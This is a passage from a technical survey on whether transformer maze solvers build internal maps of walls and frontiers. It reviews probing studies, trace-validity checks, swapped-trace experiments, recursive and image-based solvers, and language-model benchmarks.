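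The construction needs vectors with 10 + T × B entries for a search of T steps that finds up to B new nodes at each step, so the vectors must grow with the search. With 300 steps and three new cells per step, that is 910 entries, while the attention heads in the smallest model of Lehnert and colleagues use vectors with 64. A trained maze model would need a more compact code, perhaps with separate directions for columns and rows instead of one for every cell.

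This construction proves only that suitable weights exist, and it assumes heads that attend solely to the best match. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained eight-layer transformers on traces of several search methods, including searches of 4×4 mazes with blocked cells. The models performed about as well as the methods they imitated. They also assigned similar probabilities to each next step when the method picks directly from the frontier. The probabilities differed considerably for methods that work down from the root of the search tree at every step, so a model can match an algorithm's performance without following it step by step.

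### No one appears to have probed these models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have probed a maze model trained on A* traces for its frontier, its costs or its walls. The method that Ivanitskiy and colleagues used for walls would be easy to apply to such a model. The trace shows which cells are on the frontier at every step, so researchers could train one probe per cell on the vector at the token just before a close line. Token counts alone could not easily explain a successful probe.

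The decoder may not need a complete map of the walls at any one token position, since it can look up the blocked cells in the encoder's output as needed. Failing to find the walls with a probe of the decoder would therefore show little unless researchers also tested the encoder.

Costs are more informative to probe for in Dualformer than in a model that always writes them down, because Dualformer sometimes writes a trace without costs and must then order the cells without reading them from the trace. If a probe could still decode c and h from its activations, this would suggest that the model computes them internally. Researchers could then change the encoded cost of one frontier cell and see whether the model explores a different cell next. Running the same probes while Dualformer writes a path directly would test whether it internally performs any of the search it learned to write out.

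## Do written search traces show how the model solves the maze?

The A* trace that a model writes before its path does not always record how the model finds that path. When it does, a reader can see which walls the model took into account without probing any activations. In *Beyond Semantics*, first posted in May 2025 and published in revised form in 2026, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues checked traces line by line and trained models on traces that belonged to other mazes. Some of their models solved most mazes after writing a trace unrelated to the input maze, so those traces cannot describe how the models found the path. We can conclude much less from this result about what the activations contain.

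### The models and their mazes

The team trained decoder-only transformers with about 380 million parameters from random starting weights. The design is that of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, with the vocabulary cut to 944 tokens. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 cells and saw each maze about four times. The input lists the blocked cells, as it does for Searchformer. Five generators supplied the mazes:

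| Generator | How it makes a maze | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Joins cells to the maze by random walks with their loops erased, so every acyclic maze is equally likely | no |
| Kruskal | Joins separate regions at random, which leaves many short dead ends | no |
| Depth-first search | Works like the basic maze-dataset generator, which gives long corridors | no |
| Drunkard's walk | Digs out cells along a random walk, which gives caves | yes |
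| Searchformer-style | Blocks 30% to 50% of the cells at random | yes |

The first three generators make an acyclic maze on a 15×15 lattice and draw it on the larger grid, where every lattice cell and every connection takes up one open cell. That gives 225 + 224 = 449 open cells and 451 blocked ones.

The team trained one set of models on Wilson mazes and another on Searchformer-style mazes, then tested both sets on 1,000 mazes from each generator. It counted a path as correct if it was legal and reached the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest.

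### Checking a trace line by line

The team's validator reads a trace from the top and carries out each line on its own copy of the frontier and the closed set. It reports the first error it meets. The 3×3 maze from the previous section, with its start at (0,2), its goal at (1,0) and a blocked cell at (1,2), can illustrate the types of error:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Parsing error | A create line with a coordinate missing |
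| Wall exploration | "create 1 2", although that cell is blocked |
| Invalid neighbour | "create 0 0" straight after exploring (0,2), two cells away |
| Not on the frontier | "close 1 1" before any line has created (1,1) |
| Already closed | Returning to (0,2) after exploring it |
| Goal not reached | The trace ends before it closes (1,0) |
| Trace-plan mismatch | A path through (1,1), although the trace reached the goal from (0,0) |

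None of these errors concerns the order of the search. A model could ignore the costs and explore frontier cells in any order, and its trace would still pass. A valid trace is therefore a legal search of the maze, but not necessarily the one A* would carry out. The validator reports an error if the model treats a blocked cell as open. It misses the opposite mistake unless the goal becomes unreachable, because a model that treats an open cell as blocked only leaves out a create line.

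### Correct paths and valid traces

The table gives the share of correct paths, with one column for each model and its training data. The figure in brackets is the share of those paths that came with a valid trace. The two models trained on swapped traces, meaning traces from other mazes, never produced a valid one.

| Test mazes | Wilson, path only | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Searchformer-style, correct traces | Searchformer-style, swapped traces |
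|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% (97.7%) | 83.3% | 40.8% (89.0%) | 45.8% |
| Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% (97.2%) | 85.0% | 44.6% (93.0%) | 51.0% |
| Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% (92.0%) | 52.6% | 19.9% (85.4%) | 29.0% |
| Drunkard | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 62.1% (85.2%) | 95.4% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% (81.1%) | 89.1% |

Valmeekam and colleagues stress that models trained on correct traces don't always write valid ones. They argue that if the trace produced the path, every correct path should come after a valid trace. They also found correct paths after invalid traces in the original models of Lehnert and colleagues.

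However, the study's own figures show a close link between valid traces and correct paths. On Wilson mazes, only about 18 of the 799 correct paths followed an invalid trace. Across all 5,000 test mazes, roughly 98% of the Wilson model's valid traces led to a correct path, compared with about 3% of its invalid ones. For the Searchformer-style model, the figures are roughly 97% and 10%. Part of these gaps comes from pooling mazes that the models usually solve with mazes that they hardly ever solve, but the figures still don't seem to fit the "pronounced lack of correlation" that the study describes.

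The 97.7% validity rate is also good evidence that the model can keep track of a maze. A trace of 2,000 tokens has about 400 lines, so that rate works out to roughly one illegal line in 17,000. Half the grid is blocked, so guessing would produce far more illegal lines. But the model could look up the walls a few at a time, so the result doesn't require a complete map at any one token position.

### Wall errors and bookkeeping errors

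The first errors in the traces show which parts of the task go wrong most often. These figures cover all five test sets, including those that the Wilson model could not solve at all:

| First error | Wilson model | Searchformer-style model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 39.7% |
| Parsing error | 35.8% | 31.1% |
| Not on the frontier | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Trace-plan mismatch | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Wall exploration | 3.0% | 3.3% |
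| Invalid neighbour | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Goal not reached | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Already closed | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Only about 3% of all traces have errors about the maze itself, meaning blocked cells and false neighbours. Excluding parsing errors, these traces make up 14% of the Wilson model's faulty traces and 12% of the other model's. Most of the rest have bookkeeping errors, where the model explores a cell it never put on the frontier, or writes a legal search and then a different path.

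These models seem to find it easier to look up a wall in a fixed list than to keep a changing record. That fits the format, which never lists the frontier. However, a model might also explore a cell missing from the frontier because it has lost its place in the maze. Parsing errors are even harder to interpret. Many traces reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, but very few are classified as "goal not reached", so the validator probably put most of them in another category.

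Models can also learn to flag when they have just crossed a wall. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) trained small transformers partly on faulty routes through 10×10 mazes, with a special abort token after each crossing. The rate of wall crossings fell from 22.5% to 9.4%, with aborts replacing some of them. Rejecting the aborted routes and trying again raised the share of valid routes by 9.3 percentage points. The training and test routes came from the same mazes, so these models, unlike those of Valmeekam and colleagues, could store the walls in their weights.

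### Validity falls on harder mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, then tested it outside that range.

| Length of the A* trace | Correct paths | Valid traces among them |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

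Longer traces offer more chances to make a mistake, but that explains only part of the decline. If errors occurred at a constant rate per token, the 87.9% in the training range would fall to about 81% and 78% in the last two rows. The team concludes that the model learned the style of A* without its mechanism. The model certainly did not learn a procedure that works at any length. But the longer traces also reach token positions that training never covered, and a model with a sound method for updating the frontier can still fail to apply it there. Stan may have failed on long adjacency lists for the same reason.

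### Training on another maze's trace

For the swapped datasets, the team kept every maze and its correct path but shuffled the traces among the mazes. Each trace still followed the rules of A*, but for a different maze with a different start and goal. Models trained on these data learned to write the same kind of trace. Nine out of ten of these traces failed because they explored a cell that was not on the frontier or entered a wall, as expected for a search of a different maze.

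On Wilson mazes, the swapped model solved 83.3%, the normal model 79.9% and the path-only model 10.0%. The gap between the first two could be due to chance. On Searchformer-style mazes, the swapped model's lead over the normal model is far too large to be chance, and it remained when the team changed the starting weights (86.8% against 64.9%) or reshuffled the traces (86.4%). There is no path-only model for that dataset, so only the Wilson results show that a swapped trace is better than no trace.

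Training on a mix of correct and swapped traces worked less well than training on either kind alone. With 50,000 training mazes, accuracy first fell as the share of swapped traces rose, then recovered. The team infers that consistency matters more than correctness. One plausible reason is that a model trained on mixed data has to learn both to read the path off a trace and to ignore the trace, with no advance indication of which applies.

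Irrelevant traces may sometimes work better than correct ones because a normal model has to search the maze in writing, and if the search breaks down on an unfamiliar kind of maze, the path usually fails too. A swapped model can write a similar trace whatever the maze looks like. The error rates support this explanation. Parsing errors appeared in 35.8% of the Wilson model's traces, compared with 10.1% for its swapped counterpart, and in 31.1% of the normal Searchformer-style model's traces, compared with 4.5% for the swapped version.

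The swapped model's trace contains nothing about the walls around the start or the branches that lead to the goal, so the model must work these out from the input in its activations, as jirpy and Stan do when they write a path with no trace. Its success is therefore not evidence that it lacks an internal map. If anything, it needs a map more than the normal model does, because the normal model can write its search down. Probing both models for the walls or the distance to the goal would test this, but the study did not look at activations.

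### Do the extra tokens provide extra computation?

A trace also gives the model more positions at which to compute before it writes a path, which could help even if the tokens are meaningless. But tokens unrelated to the maze only let the model compute more in parallel. A result from the top layer can enter the bottom layer at a later position only through a token the model writes, and an unrelated token carries no result forward. With a swapped trace, the number of successive steps is therefore still limited by the number of layers, which is 24 in the Qwen design.

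The extra positions in a trace could help a model solve mazes. A model that merges sets of reachable cells, like the one that Saparov and colleagues studied, would have to do much of the merging at positions after the end of the input. A path-only model has very few of these positions before it must choose its first step, while a trace adds a thousand or more. Nine rounds of merging would cover 512 steps, which is longer than any path through 449 open cells. No one has shown that the swapped models work this way, but it would explain how they can solve one maze while writing about another.

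Another explanation is that the benefit comes from training. Every create line names a neighbour of the cell just explored, so the model learns which cells are adjacent even from another maze's trace. Dualformer, which had learned from traces, also did better when it wrote the path directly. Two experiments could distinguish the explanations, but the study reports neither. One would make the swapped model skip its trace at test time, and the other would train a model with a single filler token repeated in place of the trace.

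As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a repeat of the swapped-trace experiment on mazes. The closest test is by Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, two of whom also worked on the maze study. They trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial school mathematics problems, whose written solutions a program can check. The results depend on how many operations a problem needs:

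| Training solutions | 1 to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 (longer than in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Here swapped solutions were no better than none, although they added as many tokens as correct ones. Always answering zero would score about 15%. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that harder mathematics problems require more sequential steps, while the unfamiliar mazes only changed the layout of a fixed-size grid. They also cite earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens helped with a task that a model could split into parallel parts, but did not match ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This agrees with the limit described above, since irrelevant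 tokens allow more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

The researchers also scrambled solutions by putting the tokens in the first 10% of sentences in random order. None of these solutions passed the check, although nearly all of their useful content remained. An invalid trace can therefore still contain much of the computation, and a pass-or-fail check cannot distinguish it from a swapped trace.

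Extra length alone does little to help large language models either. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang, 2026) compared shorter and longer solutions that the same model wrote to the same question, following the same plan. Among 25 models, the extra tokens made essentially no difference to those trained independently as reasoners. Where the extra tokens did help, the gain was associated with passages that checked earlier work.

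*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) shows with Sokoban that correct search traces don't always help a small model. The paper ran A* as an external program that used a small transformer to choose which moves to consider, then trained a second transformer of the same size on the search traces. When trained from scratch, the second transformer did worse than the first did without any search. Larger models closed the gap to the external search. In a separate arithmetic task, writing out more of the intermediate results also closed the gap. Whether a trace helps therefore depends on whether the model is large enough to learn the search it describes.

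The maze study's own test of a pretrained model also limits its conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the traces written as English sentences:

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
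| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The team calls these results largely consistent with the others because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than it had before fine-tuning, when it solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But it did no better than the path-only version on Wilson mazes and much worse on drunkard's-walk mazes. Correct traces clearly helped on depth-first mazes, where every correct path came with a valid trace. Swapped traces have so far produced a large benefit only in models trained from scratch, which had great difficulty learning from bare paths.

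### Reinforcement learning improves paths more than traces

The team then gave its models further training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each maze, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. After 140 steps, the results on each model's own kind of maze had changed as follows:

| Model | Correct paths | Valid traces among them |
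|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97% → 98% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81% → 43% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

For the Searchformer-style model, the traces became much less valid as the paths improved, but the errors give no clear sign that the model got worse at tracking walls. Traces whose first error was exploring a cell missing from the frontier rose from 18.0% to 40.2% of the total, while those whose first error was exploring a wall cell fell from 3.3% to 1.2%. The model may have begun to skip create lines that it no longer needed, much as Dualformer learned to write shortened traces. The fall in wall errors is uncertain because the validator stops at the first error, so it misses any wall crossing that comes after a frontier error.

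After reinforcement learning, it is also less safe to assume that a swapped model's trace is irrelevant. Shuffling the training data had removed any link between trace and maze, but reinforcement learning can reward a trace that happens to help. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens a model writes from the text a person reads in them, and a trace that makes no sense as A* could still store something useful to the model. A researcher could test this by replacing the trace with one the same model wrote for another maze. If the path stayed correct, the content of the trace would be irrelevant.

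### Trace length and difficulty

The team concluded that the length of the model's trace hardly reflects the difficulty of the maze, although people often take a longer chain of reasoning as a sign that a model has worked harder on a difficult problem. They compared the length of the model's trace with the length of A*'s trace for the same maze. For the Wilson model on all five kinds of maze, the ordinary correlation was 0.01, and the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the lengths, was 0.41.

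The correlation between trace length and maze difficulty changes when familiar and unfamiliar mazes are separated. On the familiar Wilson mazes, the rank correlation was 0.98, so the model almost always wrote longer traces for harder mazes. The ordinary correlation was only 0.40, probably because a few very long traces distort it. On the unfamiliar Searchformer-style mazes, both correlations were 0.02, but the Wilson model solved none of those mazes, so these results are little evidence of how a successful search adapts to difficulty.

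The same caution applies to a result in the companion paper, *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025). They gave a Wilson-trained model 100 grids with no walls. It solved only five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the token limit. Palod and colleagues take this as evidence that trace length depends on how unfamiliar a problem is, not on how much computation it requires. The result supports the first half of that claim. But an empty grid is easy only for a solver with a general method, and every maze this model had trained on had about 450 blocked cells. Dualformer failed in a similar way when a maze had too few walls.

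### Deciding from the history instead of the current state

The many errors about the frontier raise the question of whether a model trained on traces tracks the search's current state at all. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied this in logic puzzles, graph colouring and other problems, though not in mazes. They trained small transformers on the written records of a solver that tries choices and backs up when one fails. Whether to back up depends only on the current state, so two histories that reach the same state should lead to the same decision.

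They found two problems. The first is that facts about the current state are scattered across the trace. In depth-first search, the model can back up from a node only after it has visited all the branches, and each visit appears at a different place in the trace. If the model retrieves each fact correctly 99% of the time, it gets all four of four facts right in 96% of cases, but all 32 of 32 facts in only 72%. The researchers' remedy is to restate the relevant facts at every step. A maze cell has at most three branches to check, but the frontier of an A* search can contain many cells.

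Restating the state does not stop the model from using the history, which is the second problem. In 28,420 pairs of cases, different histories had led to exactly the same written state, but an ordinary transformer chose the same next action in only 71% of the pairs. Changing the attention mask so that each step could read the problem and the current state but no earlier steps made the decisions identical in every pair.

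With the history deleted and only the problem and current state supplied, the ordinary model solved 4.8% of the logic puzzles and the masked model solved 93.4%. Neither remedy worked without the other. The architecture was not the obstacle, because an ordinary transformer trained on 100,000 separate states reached 93.0%.

Searchformer and the models of Valmeekam and colleagues also trained on growing records of past steps, without any restated frontier, so they may have the same weakness. That would mean that even a perfectly valid trace could mislead a reader, who sees the correct state on the page while the model bases its next line on some other feature of the history. A similar test on mazes would use two traces that reach the same frontier and closed set in a different order. (In the puzzles, a separate program worked out the consequences of each choice, whereas a maze model has to find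 the neighbours and walls for itself.)

### Writing out the whole grid

Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, take the restating of the state to its limit. Their transformer carries out a depth-first search, and for every possible step it writes a complete new drawing of the maze. In this small example, X is the current cell, O a cell already on the path, G the goal and @ a wall:

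```
input       first child   second child

@@@@@       @@@@@         @@@@@
@X..@       @O..@         @OX.@
@.@.@       @X@.@         @.@.@
@.@G@       @.@G@         @.@G@
@@@@@       @@@@@         @@@@@
```

An ordinary program stores these drawings in a stack and gives the model only the top one, without the rest of the history. Here the model first follows the corridor downwards. At the dead end it writes no children, so the program moves on to the second drawing. The model doesn't have to compute how far to back up or keep track of which branches it has tried.

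The model has only about 12 million parameters and was trained on 120 mazes, with 100 searches in each. On 45 new mazes of up to 31×31 cells, it completed 449 of 450 searches. The largest mazes required about 242 drawings per search, and in each drawing the model had to copy hundreds of cells correctly while changing just two.

Here the written trace does contain the state that the model uses, because the next step has no other source of information. The trace is weaker evidence that the model learned the structure of the maze by itself, because the input is a drawing, each token carries learned vectors for its row and column, and another marker shows which five cells the model may change. Futuhi and Sturtevant also report that the model does not generalise to open maps. They attribute this partly to the search, which keeps no record of visited cells outside the current path and can reach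 the same place by many routes, and partly to training only on acyclic mazes.

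## Do the findings hold for other maze formats and for large language models?

The evidence for connection features comes from small models that received every connection as a pair of cell tokens. Elsewhere, mazes are usually drawn with characters or pixels, so a model must infer the connections before using them. No published study appears to have looked for Stan's or Terry's mechanism in such a model, but tests of other formats and architectures provide partial evidence.

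### What a character grid leaves the model to infer

Here is the nine-cell maze as a character grid, with S for the start, G for the goal, # for a wall and a dot for an open space:

```
...#.
.#.#.
S#...
####.
G....
```

In an adjacency list, a head that looks one and three tokens back from a separator finds both cells of a connection in any maze. In the grid, if every character and line break is one token, the space to the left is one token back and the space above is six back. In a 30×30 grid, the space above is 31 back, so the right distance depends on the maze's width. A language model's vocabulary may also merge several characters into one token, which makes the spacing irregular. The model also has to check that both spaces are open. But the grid shows where each cell lies, which the adjacency list does not.

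*AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* tested whether a built-in two-dimensional memory helps small transformers predict where a player ends up after a series of moves. The study trained the models on character drawings of mazes with up to 4×5 cells. A model with the two-dimensional memory reached perfect accuracy on some tasks that a plain transformer did not master. Extra memory without a spatial layout gave no consistent benefit. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be working out the layout from a stream of characters.

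### Four language models and two formats

In April 2026, *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* compared the formats on four large language models. The team used 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9 and presented each maze both as an adjacency list and as a character grid. One prompt asked for the path alone, another for step-by-step reasoning before the path, and a third for an explanation after it. With step-by-step reasoning, the models gave the stored path this often:

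| | 5×5 list | 5×5 grid | 7×7 list | 7×7 grid | 9×9 list | 9×9 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

The team reasons that a model with a general map of the maze should do about equally well in both formats. Three of the four models do much better in one format than in the other. The team concludes that language models do not develop robust spatial world models, but several details make that conclusion doubtful.

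Something other than the models may be limiting the grid scores. Gemini and GPT-5-mini scored 30% to 38% on 5×5 grids and 14% to 16% on 7×7 grids with all three prompts. The other two models varied more, and Claude solved no grids when asked for the path alone. Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's score on 5×5 lists from 8% to 86%, but its score on grids stayed at 34%. If Gemini's difficulty were working out the connections, reasoning should have raised its grid score too. The example grid printed in the study has walls on both sides of the goal, so no path reaches it. That grid may only illustrate the format, but if any test grids have the same fault, no model could solve them.

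The scoring also counted a path as correct only if it matched the stored one, even though the mazes contain loops, which can create several shortest paths. There are about three extra connections at 5×5 and thirteen at 9×9. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) retrained the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent solver of 30×30 mazes. Its answers matched the stored path in 16.7% of mazes but were a shortest path in 84.6%. Those mazes can have millions of equally short routes, so the effect in a 5×5 maze should be far smaller. Ties could explain part of the decline with maze size, but they cannot easily explain the gap between the formats, because both used the same mazes.

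GPT-5-mini's results are the hardest to explain by the lack of a map of the maze. In a separate test with adjacency lists, the team asked which of two cells is closer to a third along the maze's paths. GPT-5-mini answered all 200 questions about 5×5 mazes correctly, typically by writing out the shortest paths and comparing them. It can evidently follow connections, so its 30% score for finding paths may reflect how it gave its answers or how the team scored them.

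The team also repeated the first of these questions at the end of each series. Gemini and GPT-5-mini solved it again from scratch, which the team takes as a sign that they build no lasting spatial knowledge. But a model can recompute an answer for other reasons, and reusing an answer doesn't prove that a model has a good map. Claude referred back to its earlier answers and scored the same on the repeated question as it had the first time at every size. Those scores ranged from 32% to 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

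All of this evidence is behavioural. The team did not examine activations, and acknowledges that the models may encode spatial structure without using it consistently. With an open-weight model, researchers could train probes to detect walls in mazes given as lists, then test them on the same mazes given as grids. If the probes still worked, the model would have a map that does not depend on the format, even if its paths were often wrong.

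*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) found a similar ranking with four formats. Average success was 34% for text with coordinates, 27% for a description in words, 15% for a character map and 7% for a picture. For every model and format, at least 62% of moves were legal, and usually at least 75%, so the study attributes the failures to assembling the route. However, if each move has a 75% chance of being legal, only 10% of eight-step routes have no illegal moves. Errors about single walls could therefore cause many of the failures.

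### Stronger models and larger mazes

Later models cope much better with character grids. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, tested models on 100 maze images of up to 13×13 cells, accepting any of up to 50 shortest paths per maze. He also gave two of the models the same mazes as correct text grids:

| | Image | Text grid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 90% |

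These models could evidently infer connections from characters, but mostly failed at reading the picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 96% of the mazes shown as images, but 15% without a reasoning budget. Eight of the 15 mazes it solved without that budget were nearly empty.

In their written reasoning, models usually turned the image into a text grid and then tried paths one step at a time, even when the prompt told them not to. But written reasoning does not necessarily describe the computation behind an answer, as the swapped A* traces showed. The text-grid test is better evidence of the models' approach, because supplying a correct grid greatly increased the number of correct routes.

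The latest published results for large mazes are from October 2026, when Davis and colleagues tested three language models on 50 mazes from the Maze-Hard benchmark. Each maze is a character grid of 30×30 cells, and its shortest path has at least 110 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each solved 26% of the mazes, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 12%. In April, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had solved none of 200.

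Few of the October failures involved walls. In 14 to 21 cases per model, the path reached the goal but was longer than necessary. Another 16 to 18 answers per model were malformed, nearly always because the model wrote a row of 29 characters instead of 30. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra therefore each drew a legal route in at least 27 of the 50 mazes. These two models seem to track walls better than their scores suggest, though some of that tracking may happen in the roughly 12,000 to 14,000 tokens they wrote per maze.

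### A Sudoku model organised by rows, columns and boxes

The wall probes are based on the assumption that a maze model stores one fact for each side of each cell. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found that the equivalent assumption fails for Sudoku, where every row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid must contain each digit once.

An eight-layer transformer trained on written solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles solved 97.5% of new ones. Linear probes were then trained on its vector at the marker that ends the list of given digits. Probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded about 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a digit appears anywhere in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. A researcher who had tried only the cell probes would have concluded that the model represented the board incompletely.

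Probes for which digits could still go in each empty cell were also perfect, and the reason is simple. Let r, c and b be 1 if the digit already appears in the cell's row, column or box, and 0 otherwise. Then:

digit still possible if r + c + b < 0.5

A linear probe can compute this exactly. It cannot recover the contents of a cell in the same way, because the row, column and box may each have a 5 in another cell. The probe vectors fit this explanation. For the same digit, the vectors for two cells had a cosine similarity of about 0.33 if the cells shared a row, column or box, about 0.65 if they shared two of these, and close to zero if they shared none.

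To test whether the model used this information, Kniazev and Fijalkow altered the activations as if a digit had already been placed. The model's top prediction changed in up to 99.7% of cases. But it also changed in at least 95% of cases when they altered the earliest layers, before the row, column and box representation had formed, so this result alone is weak evidence that the model used the representation. Removing individual attention heads, a more specific test, made illegal digits more likely in the rows, columns or box that the head attended to, and slightly less likely in a comparison region.

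For mazes, this means that weak results from wall probes are poor evidence that a model lacks a map. Hallway might, for example, store whole corridors or only the next cell. Models don't always use larger units such as corridors, since Terry's features correspond closely to single connections. Its autoencoder found those features without labels for walls or connections, so they are less likely to merely reflect the researchers' own categories.

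### Recursive solvers of 30×30 mazes

Recursive models apply the same layers many times and revise a complete answer, instead of writing a path cell by cell. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million parameters, takes in a grid of 900 characters and marks a route on it. It keeps two vectors for each cell, a low-level state that it updates often and a high-level state that it updates less often and uses to produce the answer. *Less is More* (2025), which introduced the smaller Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), reinterprets the high-level state as the current answer and the low-level state as working notes.

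*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports that linear probes can read walls from HRM's earliest states. This is much less surprising than jirpy's wall map, because the character at each position already shows whether the cell is blocked, and the model adds the input again at every low-level update.

Every Maze-Hard maze has a route from start to goal, so the probes described earlier for whether these two cells are connected must concern whether the model's own path joins them. Their high accuracy is therefore evidence about the state of the model's answer, not the layout of the maze. If most of HRM's paths are connected, a probe that always answered "yes" would also score well.

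The study then removed the directions that the probes had found, which changed the model's paths no more than removing random directions did. The model can recover a deleted wall from the input at the next update, which weakens this result as evidence against a wall map. The removal tests on Terry had a similar weakness.

Larger changes had clear effects. Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze at the fifth of 16 steps or later ruined 43% to 56% of valid paths. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step. This only partly fits the view in *Less is More* that the high-level state stores the answer, since a stored answer should matter before the end. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* suggests that HRM forms most of the route during its first update and that the low-level state then carries it. However, a state from another maze could ruin a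 path for many reasons. The evidence would be more convincing if the other maze's route appeared in the answer.

The study also trained sparse autoencoders on HRM. Switching off the 50 most active features lowered the share of valid paths by 3.0 percentage points, and switching off 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. The study concludes that the computation is spread widely across the state. But it ranked features by how active they were and, unlike Spies and colleagues, did not look for features tied to particular walls or connections. HRM could have such features even if they are not among the most active.

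*Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) changes the state of one cell in both HRM and TRM and measures how far the effect spreads. A useful version for mazes would compare the effect between two neighbouring cells with and without a wall between them. If the model uses the walls, a change should spread more readily when there is no wall.

Davis and colleagues designed a recursive solver so that its progress would be readable. Between steps, it keeps only a record of whether each cell is on the route, off it or undecided. With 1.8 million parameters, it solved 99.8% of Maze-Hard. A reader can follow which cells it has ruled out, but the record doesn't include the walls, which remain in the input, and the reasons for ruling out a cell are still hidden in each step's activations.

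### Solvers that work on images

In *TACIT*, Medeiros (2026) trained a transformer with about 20 million parameters to turn a picture of an acyclic maze into the same picture with the route in red. Early in training, the walls became sharp while the routes were still fragmented. Medeiros takes this as a sign that the model learned the maze's constraints first. But 90% to 95% of the pixels are the same in both pictures, so the model could reproduce the walls by learning to leave most of the image unchanged, without learning that walls block a path.

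The trained model changes the picture gradually, from t = 0 to t = 1. In 20 test mazes, Medeiros detected no part of the route before t = 0.70 and almost all of it by t = 0.72. He compares this to a sudden insight and concludes that the model finds the route as a whole, without searching from one end.

A simpler explanation follows from the training method, which teaches the model to move each pixel in a straight line from its old colour to its new one:

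colour at time t = (1 − t) · old colour + t · new colour

A route pixel goes from white to red, so its green and blue values should both equal 1 − t. At t = 0.70 they reach 0.3. A detector that counts a pixel as red once these values drop below about 0.3 would find the whole route at that moment in every maze, which would explain why the timing did not vary. Medeiros also describes a faint pink tint along the whole route before t = 0.3, which fits a steady fade much better than a sudden discovery.

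The training target at t = 0 is already the full difference between the two pictures, so the model has to work out the route in its first pass through eight layers. Accuracy was nearly the same with five passes as with 100, which supports this. If so, the intermediate pictures show an answer fading in, and any search for the route would have taken place in the activations, which Medeiros did not probe.

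*Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) makes the task harder by leaving out position information for the features of a 39×39 maze image. Its recurrent model predicts the moves from start to goal and revises them over 50 internal steps. On average it got 61.6% of mazes completely right, compared with 37.4% for its predecessor, and the best training run reached 90.7%. To succeed under these conditions, a model must recover much of the maze's spatial structure from the image, but one cannot tell from the scores whether it stores individual walls, connections or only the route.
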